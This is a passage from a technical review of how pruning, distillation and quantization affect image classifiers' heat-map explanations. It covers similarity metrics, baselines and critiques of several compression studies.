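Correlation gives unrelated random maps a score of about zero, but it ignores any constant added to a whole map. Both cosine and correlation may reveal little about what a network relies on, as the toy horse detector shows. The pruned version is the only one that needs the tag, yet the relevances of its three inputs have a cosine of 0.94 and a correlation of 0.995 with those of the original. The rounded version has a cosine of 0.97, but its correlation is undefined because its three relevances are equal.

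Spearman correlation replaces each value by its rank and then applies the same formula. This keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the result, but it also makes faint background pixels count as much as strong ones. *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, a study of chest X-rays, also uses mutual information. This measures how well the values in one map predict those in the other, so a map and its exact negative count as a perfect match.

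None of these measures takes account of which pixels are neighbours, so a thin outline that shifts by two pixels counts as a complete miss. The structural similarity index compares small windows instead:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each map within the window, $\sigma_{ab}$ is the covariance of the two maps, and the small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The overall score is the average over all windows. A window that is blank in both maps scores 1, so if both maps are blank over 80% of the image, the average can be 0.8 even when they have nothing in common elsewhere.

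*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* measures stability by overlap. It takes the 20% of pixels with the highest values in each map, $S_a$ and $S_b$, and computes their intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}.$$

Two unrelated masks that each cover 20% of the image share 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of it. Together they cover 20 + 20 − 4 = 36%, so the chance level of overlap is 4/36, or about 0.11. For masks that each cover a fraction $p$ of the image, the chance level is $p/(2-p)$. At an overlap of 0.5, each mask shares two thirds of its pixels with the other.

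Overlap ignores the order of pixels within the top 20% and everything below the cut-off, so it is insensitive to small shortcuts. Suppose a copyright tag that covers 1% of the image enters the compressed network's top 20% and pushes out another 1%. The two masks still share 19% of the image and together cover 21%, so the overlap is 0.90, which most readers would take as proof of stability. With a cut-off of 5%, the same change lowers the overlap to 0.67. *An approach based on class activation maps* (2025), which studies the effects of data augmentation, reports overlap at cut-offs of 20%, 10% and 5%, along with both kinds of correlation.

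Averaging over images can hide a change too. If 95 of 100 images have identical maps and the other five have an overlap of 0.1, the mean is still 0.955. A shortcut that matters in only a few images would therefore be easier to see in the lowest scores than in the mean.

### Chance levels on real images

The figure of 0.11 holds only if the two maps have nothing in common. Even unrelated networks tend to have somewhat similar maps, because photographers put objects near the middle and many explanation methods respond to edges. The real chance level is therefore higher, and researchers have to measure it.

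Comparing two networks' heat maps of different images from the same class shows how much of their similarity doesn't depend on the particular image. *AtomEx* (2026) explains a vision transformer through smaller models that imitate it, and checks whether models trained from different random seeds divide an image into the same groups of pixels. On average, 73% of the pixels that both models counted as evidence for "beagle" lay in matching groups, and 87% for "school bus". When the second model's map came from a different image of the same class, the figures were still 29% and 35%. A compression study could compare the original network's map of one horse photograph with the compressed network's map of another. If the similarity is barely lower than for maps of the same photograph, it mostly reflects where horses usually appear in photographs.

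Another baseline for judging how similar two heat maps are comes from replacing the trained weights with random ones, the test used in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomized every convolutional and linear layer and compared the maps from before and after on 565 images. Maps from the epsilon rule of relevance propagation still had a similarity of 0.34 on VGG-16 and 0.25 on ResNet-50. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the test on a crop disease classifier with 40 images. When only the final classifier layer was random, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM but 0.75 for SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. A SmoothGrad correlation of 0.75 between an original and a compressed network would therefore not show that the two rely on the same features.

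Smoother maps also tend to look more alike. In *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025) show that under the gamma rule, one layer can increase the total absolute relevance by at most a factor of

$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma},$$

where $c$ is the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any unit in the layer. For the earlier unit with contributions of 1.0 and −0.9, the factor is 19 when $\gamma = 0$ and 2.6 when $\gamma = 1$. A higher $\gamma$ thus suppresses noise, and with it some of the difference between two networks. At the extreme, a method that always spread relevance evenly over the image would give every pair of networks a perfect cosine and tell us nothing about either.

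### Localisation

The usual localisation score is the share of positive relevance that falls inside an outline $M$:

$$\frac{\sum_{p \in M} \max(R_p, 0)}{\sum_p \max(R_p, 0)}.$$

The score's chance level is the share of the image that the object's outline covers. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* uses this baseline for lesions in scans. If a horse fills 60% of the photograph, a score of 0.65 is only slightly better than the 0.60 that evenly spread relevance would get.

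Measuring only how much of the outline the map covers gives a high score to a map that spreads everywhere. This score can differ greatly from the share of the map that lies inside the outline. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared heat maps for a diagnosis of drowning with regions that people had marked on the scans. VGG16's map covered 90% of the marked region, but only 37% of the map lay inside it. For AlexNet, an older network, the two figures were 67% and 66%.

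A simpler test counts the images in which the map's highest value falls inside the outline. Because it uses only one pixel per map, a tiny change in two nearly equal peaks can turn a hit into a miss. A high score also doesn't show that the maps reflect what the classifier has learned. In *FedXCrop*, SmoothGrad's highest values fell on leaf lesions more often than Grad-CAM's did, but its maps depended largely on low-level image structure.

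Neither score detects a shift of relevance within the object, such as from the horse's head to its legs, or within the background, such as from grass to a tag. Someone who already suspects a shortcut can outline the suspected feature instead of the object.

### Deletion, insertion and the perturbation curve

A deletion test, also called pixel-flipping, replaces the pixels of an image with a neutral value, starting with those the heat map ranks as most relevant, and records the network's output after each step. As Maeß and colleagues explain, a smaller area under the resulting curve means the map better identifies the pixels that matter. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first, so a larger area indicates a better map.

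The area over the perturbation curve expresses deletion as an average relative drop. If $p^{(0)}$ is the probability of the class on the intact image and $p^{(t)}$ the probability after step $t$ of $T$,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p^{(0)} - p^{(t)}}{p^{(0)}}.$$

If a probability falls from 0.9 to 0.45, 0.18 and 0.09, the drops from the starting value are 50%, 80% and 90%, which average to a score of 0.73. Dividing by the starting value makes a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 count as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45, which matters when pruning has made a network less confident. The pruning study of medical images uses twenty steps and leaves out images with a starting probability below 0.01.

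If a compressed network is so fragile that it loses confidence whichever pixels are deleted, its score will be high even for a poor map. Deleting pixels in random order provides a baseline, and the gap between the curves for random order and the map's order is more informative than the score alone.

To compare more directly what two networks rely on, a researcher can delete pixels in the order the original network's map ranks them, highest first, and record the compressed network's output. If the output falls as steeply as it does with the compressed network's own ranking, the compressed network still relies on the pixels that mattered in the original. A test of faithfulness does not measure whether two networks rely on the same thing. For example, the Fisher vector classifier's map of the copyright tag would easily pass a deletion test.

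Some studies also measure how concentrated a map is. Maeß and colleagues describe a measure that divides each absolute value by their total to get shares $\bar R_p$, then computes the entropy $-\sum_p \bar R_p \log \bar R_p$. For a Grad-CAM grid of 14 × 14 cells, the entropy ranges from 0, when one cell holds all the relevance, to 5.3, when all cells are equal. Entropy doesn't depend on location, so a map concentrated on the horse's head can score the same as one concentrated on the tag.

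### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Nobody can inspect a heat map for each of a million images. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) add in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that people who try tend to be limited by what they know to look for. Spectral Relevance Analysis, which exposed the aeroplane classifier's reliance on padding, automatically groups the heat maps first, so a person needs to examine only a few groups.

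It begins by computing a relevance map for every image of interest and shrinking the maps to a common size. Each map then becomes a node in a graph. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, give a standard formula for the strength of the link between maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

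The strength of the link between two maps is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how fast it falls. Analysts often keep only the links between each map and its nearest neighbours.

Analysts find the groups using the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the link strengths and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the total link strength of each node. If the graph consists of separate pieces, $L$ has one eigenvalue of zero for each piece. For example, suppose two identical heat maps highlight the horse, two identical ones highlight the tag, and no links connect the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. Real groups are never completely separate, so analysts look for a large jump after several small values. The eigenvectors of those small values provide a short list of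 coordinates for each heat map, which an ordinary clustering algorithm uses to group the maps.

A person then looks at images from each group and works out what the network was using. Lapuschkin and colleagues found four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In two of them the classifier was using the copyright tag, in portrait-format photographs in one group and landscape-format photographs in the other. The tag seems to have formed two groups because its position differed. Someone has to interpret the groups because they don't correspond exactly to strategies.

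An analyst could use the method to compare two networks by pooling their maps of the same images, scaling every map to the same total and grouping them all together. Each image would then have two group labels, one per network. Suppose the tag group contained 20 of the original network's 100 horse maps and 35 of the compressed network's, including maps of the same 20 images. The analyst could then look at each of the 15 images that had moved into the tag group. Lapuschkin and colleagues note that the method can separate classifiers even when their predictions look the same. However, a slight but systematic difference between the networks' maps, such as the texture of the noise, could split the maps by network instead of by strategy.

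Small groups are a bigger problem for Spectral Relevance Analysis. Delzer and Bender recently used it to label subgroups of images, because several methods for removing shortcuts need to know which images contain the shortcut. They trained networks on sets of 1,000 images in which a shortcut usually agreed with the label, leaving as few as ten images in the smallest subgroups. For simple synthetic images, with background brightness as the shortcut, at least 81% of the subgroup labels in every subgroup were correct. For faces where a bold watermark went with smiling, only six of the 30 non-smiling faces that the method put in the bold-watermark group belonged there. For hair colour, with gender as the shortcut, it produced no usable subgroup labels and often grouped the photographs by background colour.

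Automatic clustering almost never worked in these tests, so Delzer and Bender drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots. They knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found the same groups. If compression changed a network's strategy on only a few images, a pooled analysis could easily miss the change.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Running a randomized method such as LIME several times on the original network shows how similar its explanations are when nothing has changed. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) tested models of students in online courses and found that feature scores varied much less across five runs of the explainer than across five models trained from different seeds. LIME may be noisier on images, while the usual forms of relevance propagation, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients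 involve no random sampling.

Retraining can change heat maps considerably even when accuracy stays the same. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 ResNet-18 networks to accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image, they computed the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) $\lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\mu$ is the average map and $\sigma$ is the spread across networks. If each network's map is the average plus independent noise, the maps of two networks should have a cosine similarity of roughly $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$. The table gives their ratios for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the cosines that this formula implies. SHAP and DeepLIFT are two other methods that divide an output among the inputs.

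| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied cosine between two seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM looks by far the most consistent, but this may be partly because its maps have no negative values. Even unrelated random maps with values between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of 1.7. However, Woerl and colleagues got a similar ranking when they used structural similarity on four images.

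Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that cosine similarity misses small but important changes. They instead trained a simple classifier to identify which of two networks a heat map came from. Their consistency score is 100% if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0% if it is always right. For networks that diagnose fluid in the lungs from chest X-rays, consistency between networks trained from different random seeds was about 33% with SHAP, meaning the classifier was right 83% of the time. For single networks that read handwritten digits, consistency was between 0 and 7%. These low scores show that the maps differ systematically, but they don't measure the size of the difference, because the classifier could succeed by using a faint difference that recurs in the same few pixels.

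*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that 40 to 60% of the most important units in text models differed between random seeds. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) found that three vision transformers trained on the same data distribution had three qualitatively different patterns of explanation.

Networks that share most of their weights seem to produce more similar heat maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, took pretrained image networks, kept their weights fixed and trained only a small add-on to predict how authentic a picture seems to people. Over ten training runs, heat maps were typically stable within an architecture, but agreement between architectures was weak. A compressed network also inherits its weights from the original, so its maps should normally be closer to the original's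 than those of a network trained from a new seed. If rounding the weights changes the maps as much as a new seed does, the change is large. Woerl and colleagues suspect that maps differ between seeds partly because the networks focus on different features of the same object, which would mean the difference is not just noise.

Summing relevance over regions may give a steadier comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) ranks the regions of an image by their attribution scores and correlates the rankings of different models. Most of these correlations were stable across seeds, even though individual heat maps can vary.

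When pruning includes fine-tuning, the original network needs the same extra training, with the same data and number of steps but no pruning. Otherwise the comparison can't separate the effect of removing weights from the effect of more training. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* has a related problem because its four pruning methods differ in whether training follows. Two choose the weights to remove before the network learns the medical task, and the network then trains without them. The other two remove weights from a finished network, with no further training. The paper credits the first two, which use gradients to choose weights, with preserving explanations better under heavy pruning, but it acknowledges the difference in training.

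The result also depends on which images are compared. The same study averages overlap over all test images with a positive label, including those the pruned network gets wrong. At high sparsity, a low average may therefore mean only that the network has stopped recognising the disease. Restricting the comparison to images that both networks classify correctly removes this effect, but also discards cases where a change of strategy led to an error. Researchers should therefore report the misclassified images separately rather than drop them.

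## The case that compression moves a network's attention to the wrong evidence

A large network can recognise a cat by its ears, its fur and its outline all at once. A small one has fewer units in which to store such features, and ordinary training gives it no reason to prefer them to the sofa that often appears under a cat. It may therefore keep whichever cues predict the label most cheaply, and its heat maps would then drift off the animal even where it still answers "cat". (Researchers often call the regions marked in a heat map the network's "attention". They do not mean the attention layers of a transformer.)

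Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) state the strongest version of this view in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*. They argue that compression squeezes a network's decision procedures into a smaller space, forcing it to replace its usual procedures with shortcuts and hints that people can't make sense of. They had in mind cars and wearable health monitors, which need small networks. If a network in one of these devices makes a mistake, an investigator may use a heat map to work out why.

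### Smaller networks and object outlines

Park and colleagues took a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on the 5,717 training photographs of PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection that contained the tagged horses. They then compressed the network in three ways. For unstructured pruning, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each of 16 rounds, fine-tuning for 30 passes through the data each time, until about 97% of the weights were gone. For structured pruning, they removed 70% of the channels in one step and fine-tuned for 60 passes. For distillation, they trained new students with VGG16's layout but half, a quarter or an eighth as many channels in each layer.

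They made Grad-CAM maps for 1,449 photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Their main score is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random pixel inside the outline has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. On a scale of 0 to 100, a random map scores about 50. They scored each network only on images it had classified correctly.

| Network | Parameters | Agreement with outlines | Highest value inside outline | Mean average precision |
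| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 15.22M | 88.79 | 80.21% | 91.83 |
| Unstructured pruning | 0.53M | 84.13 | 75.43% | 87.42 |
| Structured pruning | 3.27M | 79.98 | 75.29% | 83.76 |
| Distillation, one eighth of the channels | 0.29M | 78.74 | 67.26% | 76.91 |

The distilled student's agreement with the outlines was about a quarter lower than the original's, measured from the chance level of 50. Counting only correct answers probably makes the compressed networks look better than they are, because they recognise fewer objects and the ones they miss are likely harder.

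Agreement with the outlines also fell as the students got smaller, as the view predicts. It was 82.53 for the student with half the channels, 80.61 for the one with a quarter and 78.74 for the one with an eighth. The cosine similarity between the student's maps and the original's also fell, from 0.705 to 0.650 to 0.563.

The fall is not limited to Grad-CAM. With layer-wise relevance propagation, agreement fell from 85.29 to 79.60 after distillation, 81.60 after structured pruning and 81.55 after unstructured pruning. Two related methods, Excitation Backprop and relative attributing propagation, also gave lower scores for all three compressed networks. The relevance propagation result is weaker evidence than it appears, because Park and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with $\beta = 0$. Maps from that rule hardly depend on the class, which matters because many PASCAL VOC photographs contain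 several kinds of object.

A bigger problem is that the compressed networks were also less accurate. Park and colleagues say that compression can destroy a network's explanations even when its performance matches the original's, but on PASCAL VOC mean average precision fell by between 4 and 15 points. Their ImageNet experiment is closer to what the claim needs. They removed 60% of a network's weights in one step and fine-tuned it for ten passes. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73.31% against 73.37%, while agreement with the outlines fell from 81.64 to 76.01. (This experiment includes misclassified images, because the outlined photographs had no usable class labels.)

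This is the best single result for the view, but lack of space may not be what caused it. When Park and colleagues removed 90% of the weights instead of 60%, a quarter as many remained, yet agreement fell by only another 0.6 points, to 75.43. If lack of space were moving the maps off the object, agreement should have fallen further. Something common to both pruned networks may have caused much of the fall, and the obvious candidate is the fine-tuning. An unpruned network with the same ten passes of extra training would have tested this, but the comparison doesn't include one.

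Agreement with the outlines does not follow the number of parameters on PASCAL VOC either. The network with 0.53 million parameters agreed better than both the one with 3.27 million and the half-width student, which has nearly four million, roughly a quarter of the original's. Scattered pruning leaves every channel in place, so the parameter count may understate how much room the pruned networks have. The pruned networks also inherit weights trained on ImageNet, while the students start from random weights and train only on PASCAL VOC. Lapuschkin and colleagues thought that earlier training on ImageNet had helped their network recognise horses by the horse itself. The lack of that training could explain some of what looks like an effect of size.

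### Matching the original's heat maps

Park and colleagues also proposed a remedy, and its success counts against their own explanation. During distillation or fine-tuning, they add a penalty for any difference between the compressed network's heat maps and the original's. Let $A_c$ be the activations of channel $c$ in the last convolutional layer and $y$ the score of the class that the original network ranks first. As in Grad-CAM, each channel gets a weight $U_c$, the sum of the gradients of $y$ over its positions, and the map is

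$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c U_c A_c\Big).$$

With $M_t$ for the original's map, $M_s$ for the compressed network's and $L$ for the usual training loss, the new loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \lambda\left\lVert \frac{M_s}{\lVert M_s\rVert} - \frac{M_t}{\lVert M_t\rVert} \right\rVert,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing each map by its length means that only the pattern counts. The squared distance between the two scaled maps equals $2(1 - \cos)$, so a cosine of 0.563 gives a distance of 0.93 and a cosine of 0.842 gives 0.56. In effect, the penalty trains the network to raise its cosine similarity with the original.

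The method uses the original network's heat maps instead of hand-drawn outlines, because they agree with the outlines better than the compressed network's maps do. One version drops random channels from the sum at each training step, so that the compressed network can't learn merely to imitate one finished map. This version gave the following results.

| Compression | Agreement with outlines, plain | Agreement with outlines, matched | Mean average precision, plain | Mean average precision, matched |
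| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstructured pruning | 84.13 | 88.45 | 87.42 | 89.96 |
| Structured pruning | 79.98 | 88.34 | 83.76 | 89.07 |
| Distillation, one eighth of the channels | 78.74 | 88.06 | 76.91 | 80.86 |

The matched student has the same 0.29 million parameters as the plain one, yet its heat maps score within a point of those from a network fifty times its size on agreement with the object outlines. Small size alone therefore does not force a network's heat maps off the object. Matching recovered 93% of the lost agreement but only about a quarter of the lost mean average precision, so the student remained less accurate than the larger network.

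Besides lack of space, Park and colleagues also suggest that the problem arises because ordinary compression preserves a network's predictions without regard to anything else. The experiment does not rule out this second explanation. Compression can change what the network relies on, and the usual training loss does not prevent it. Ordinary compression gives the same bad result under either explanation, but under the second, the remedy is a different loss rather than a larger network.

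The kind of map matters too. A simpler penalty, which adds up the squared activations of all channels regardless of class, raised the smallest student's agreement only to 81.99. But the highest value fell inside the outline for 78.49% of the images, almost as often as for the original. So a student can learn roughly where the object is, but not how far it extends, from maps without class information.

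Grad-CAM was both the training target and the main test, so other explanation methods are more informative about the matched student. With relevance propagation, its agreement rose from 79.60 to 82.46, about half of the way back to 85.29. With Excitation Backprop and relative attributing propagation, it recovered about three quarters of the drop. The improvement therefore extends partly beyond Grad-CAM. The part that appears only in Grad-CAM may mean that the student learned to produce the right map while still partly relying on other evidence.

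Park and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and training a separate classifier on what was left. Removing the pixels ranked highest by the matched student's maps harmed the new classifier almost as much as using the original network's maps, and more than removing pixels at random. But this procedure only tests whether the marked pixels carry information about the label, not whether the student uses them.

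### What distilled students learn from a teacher

Later work on distillation greatly strengthens the case that size is not the cause. *Good Teachers Explain* (Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the waterbird task in which every training photograph shows a waterbird in front of water or a landbird in front of land. The teacher was a ResNet-50 that the same researchers had guided, in an earlier study, to rely on the bird. On test images with the backgrounds swapped, the teacher was right 61.2% of the time, while four students distilled in the ordinary way were right only 20.5% to 27.5%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the students were mostly relying on the background even though their teacher was not.

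This is the clearest example of a distilled network that uses the wrong evidence, and it does not depend on a heat map. The training images did not favor the bird as evidence, and the teacher's class probabilities evidently did not favor it enough. But the worst of the four students was ConvNeXt-Tiny, which is about as large as the teacher. ShuffleNet, many times smaller, did slightly better, at 23.1%. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues added a penalty for differences between the Grad-CAM maps, the four students reached 32.2% to 37.8%, with ConvNeXt-Tiny again last.

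Matching helped less when data were plentiful. In an experiment distilling a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, matching raised the student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9% with 50 images per class, but with the full training set accuracy was 71.8% with or without it. PASCAL VOC is a small dataset, which may be why Park and colleagues saw large gains in precision there.

Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, held size constant in a different way, by training the same small network, MobileNetV3-small, five times on each of five mixtures of ordinary labels and the outputs of a ResNet-50 teacher. All the mixtures gave a mean accuracy between 80.5% and 84.4%, against 81.5% for the teacher, so a loss of accuracy can't explain a difference in the maps. The students trained on labels alone scored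 best among the students on two measures of faithfulness and two of localisation. On three of these four measures, the teacher also did better than the distilled students. The study covers only one teacher, one student design and 50 ImageNet classes, but it suggests that distillation itself can harm the maps.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found the reverse on PASCAL VOC with B-cos networks, which are designed to produce explanations of their outputs. For a student trained on labels alone, 50.0% of the relevance fell inside the boxes around objects. Ordinary distillation raised this to 60.1%, and matching the teacher's heat maps raised it to 71.1%, compared with 75.7% for the teacher. The teacher came from their earlier study, where they had trained it to keep its maps inside the boxes, which probably explains why their result differs. A student may learn to rely on some of the same evidence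 as its teacher, so whether distillation improves or harms its maps would depend on the teacher.

### Five image networks at 8 and 4 bits

Park and colleagues expected their loss to work for quantization too, but tested it only with pruning and distillation. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, has since used a similar loss in quantization-aware training of a small vision transformer for medical images. The trained network's heat maps had a mean rank correlation of 0.994 with those of the 8-bit version made for deployment. But the training had already simulated the rounding, so the correlation shows that the conversion worked and gives little information about how a quantized network differs from a full-precision one.

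Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared Grad-CAM and LIME maps before and after quantization. They fine-tuned five pretrained image networks on two tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles, and then quantized the weights to 8 and to 4 bits without retraining. Their quantizer chooses the rounded weights of each unit so that the layer's output stays close to the original's.

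| Network | Grad-CAM correlation, 8 bits | Grad-CAM correlation, 4 bits | LIME correlation, 8 bits | LIME correlation, 4 bits | LIME top-20% overlap, 8 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.799 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 | 0.692 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 | 0.432 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 | 0.168 |
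| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 | 0.143 |

The results differ much more between networks than between 8 and 4 bits. DenseNet161 hardly changed. For EfficientNet-B0, the overlap of 0.143 at 8 bits is close to the chance level of 0.11, so LIME marked almost unrelated parts of the image before and after quantization. If these numbers reflect what the network relies on, even 8-bit rounding, which engineers usually regard as harmless, can replace nearly all of the evidence a network uses.

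According to the title, the predictions stayed the same, but Rabbi and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the individual networks, only "a marginal reduction" overall. In the one example they show, EfficientNet-B0's confidence dropped from 0.924 to 0.539 at 8 bits, which is close to chance with two classes. One image proves little, but such a drop would be surprising if 8-bit rounding had left the network nearly intact. This quantizer may simply have worked badly on EfficientNet-B0, in which case the result is weaker evidence about 8-bit quantization in general.

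Rabbi and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, and the scores barely changed. For DenseNet161 with Grad-CAM, the gap between the insertion and deletion scores was 0.368 at full precision and 0.364 at 4 bits. For EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.243 to 0.291. The largest clear loss was for VGG19 with LIME, from 0.425 to 0.336. They conclude that quantization does not noticeably change the features behind the original predictions. This seems to conflict with their title, and it doesn't follow from the tests, because they tested each map only on its own network, and a network that relies on a wrong cue can also pass that test.

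Some of the original maps did poorly on these tests. For MobileNetV2 at full precision, LIME's insertion score exceeded its deletion score by only 0.056, compared with 0.425 for VGG19. LIME was apparently not finding the regions that drove MobileNetV2's predictions even before quantization, so the low correlation of 0.384 afterwards is poor evidence that quantization changed what the network relies on.

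Rabbi and colleagues looked at the images that the original network classified correctly and the quantized one got wrong. For these images, the Grad-CAM maps from before and after quantization usually had a negative correlation, with averages as low as −0.626 for some networks, and their overlap was mostly below 0.12. They take this as a sign that the errors come from a shift in the evidence the network uses. But they don't specify which class the maps explain. If each map explains its own network's prediction, one might show the evidence for pizza and the other the evidence for steak, for example. Those regions would differ, and could well be opposites, even if both networks weighed every feature in almost the same way. There also can't have been many images that only the quantized network got wrong, because accuracy fell only marginally and the two datasets contain 1,250 and 1,000 images.

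### Architecture, small datasets and LIME's noise

Rabbi and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. In DenseNet161, every layer within a block receives the outputs of all earlier ones, and they suggest that this reuse of features limits the harm from rounding errors. They think VGG19 is stable because it is a plain sequence of convolutions, and that ResNet18's skip connections protect it only partly. MobileNetV2 uses depthwise separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own before mixing the channels, and they think this preserves the broad pattern of attention but distorts its details. They attribute EfficientNet-B0's fragility to compound scaling, which enlarges a network's depth, width and input resolution together.

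The last explanation can't be right as it stands, because EfficientNet-B0 is the base model that was enlarged by compound scaling, not a product of that scaling. A better explanation is that EfficientNet-B0, like MobileNetV2, uses depthwise convolutions. A 3 × 3 depthwise filter has only nine weights, so the rounding errors in its output have fewer chances to cancel than in an ordinary convolution, which sums over many channels. This would account for both fragile networks, but it is still a guess, since the study did not vary the type of convolution while keeping everything else fixed.

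VGG19 is also nearly as stable as DenseNet161 but has no dense connections, so they can't be necessary for stability. These two networks are the largest of the five and the two fragile ones are the smallest, so spare capacity would explain the ranking about as well as architecture does. The study has only one or two trained copies of each design, too few to distinguish these explanations. Rabbi and colleagues cite earlier work on quantization-aware training that also found EfficientNet-B0 highly sensitive, so its last place here probably isn't due to these two datasets alone.

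Rabbi and colleagues acknowledge that testing only two small two-class tasks is a limitation. Such tasks may exaggerate how much compression changes what a network relies on. Any one of many features, such as the round shape, the melted cheese or the colour of the meat, is enough to tell pizza from steak, so a network could switch between them without making more mistakes. A classifier with a thousand classes has less freedom to switch, because a feature that separates pizza from steak may not separate pizza from a dozen other round foods.

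LIME's random sampling adds noise. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran it ten times on each of 100 ImageNet pictures with an unchanged network and found a rank agreement of 0.889 between runs. Noise might therefore explain most of the gap between ResNet18's correlation of 0.825 at 8 bits and a perfect 1, although the two measures are not identical. It is far too small to explain EfficientNet-B0's correlation of 0.228.

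The noise can be much worse in some conditions. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) shows one picture for which two random seeds gave maps with an overlap below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples. It traces this to how LIME weights its samples. With 20 patches and the default setting, a sample with half its patches masked gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so nearly all the samples have almost no effect on the map. *SAM* (2020) also found that LIME maps often change with the seed and the number of samples. More samples should help eventually, since *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proved that the maps settle near a fixed limit as the number grows.

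The noise in LIME maps also depends on the network. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) points out that LIME cannot produce a reasonable explanation if the network gives almost the same output for every masked image, because the linear model then has almost no variation to fit. A quantized network whose confidence stays near 0.5 would be at risk of this. The LIME maps for the 8-bit and 4-bit versions of EfficientNet-B0 had a correlation of only 0.162. If quantization had moved the network from the food to one wrong cue, such as the plate, I would expect those two sets of maps to be more alike. The weak correlations among all three versions look more like noise, or like the result of rounding disturbing the network differently each time.

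Rabbi and colleagues don't report a second LIME run on the full-precision EfficientNet-B0, which would have been the simplest control for sampling noise. But sampling noise can't explain two of their results. ResNet18's LIME correlation fell from 0.825 at 8 bits to 0.556 at 4 bits, and the average drop per image was about three times its standard deviation. Sampling noise alone should have affected both comparisons about equally. Grad-CAM involves no random sampling, yet its correlation for EfficientNet-B0 was only 0.670 at 8 bits, so something in that network did change, though probably less than the LIME results suggest.

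### Changed maps without a consistent direction

Schwaiger, Schwienbacher and Roscher (2022), in *Beyond Test Accuracy*, controlled accuracy more closely. They trained three networks, LeNet-5 (about 62,000 parameters), SqueezeNet (about 750,000) and ResNet-18 (about 11 million), on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and on a set of German traffic signs. Then they pruned up to 72.5% of the weights, quantized the networks to 8 bits, or did both. They also tried 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations, but excluded about half of those networks because they failed badly.

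In the remaining networks, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but pruning changed up to 7.5% of individual predictions and shifted the accuracy for a single class by as much as 15 points. Pruning affected SqueezeNet the most and ResNet-18 the least. LeNet-5 was in between, although it has only a twelfth of SqueezeNet's parameters, so here too the smallest network was not the most fragile.

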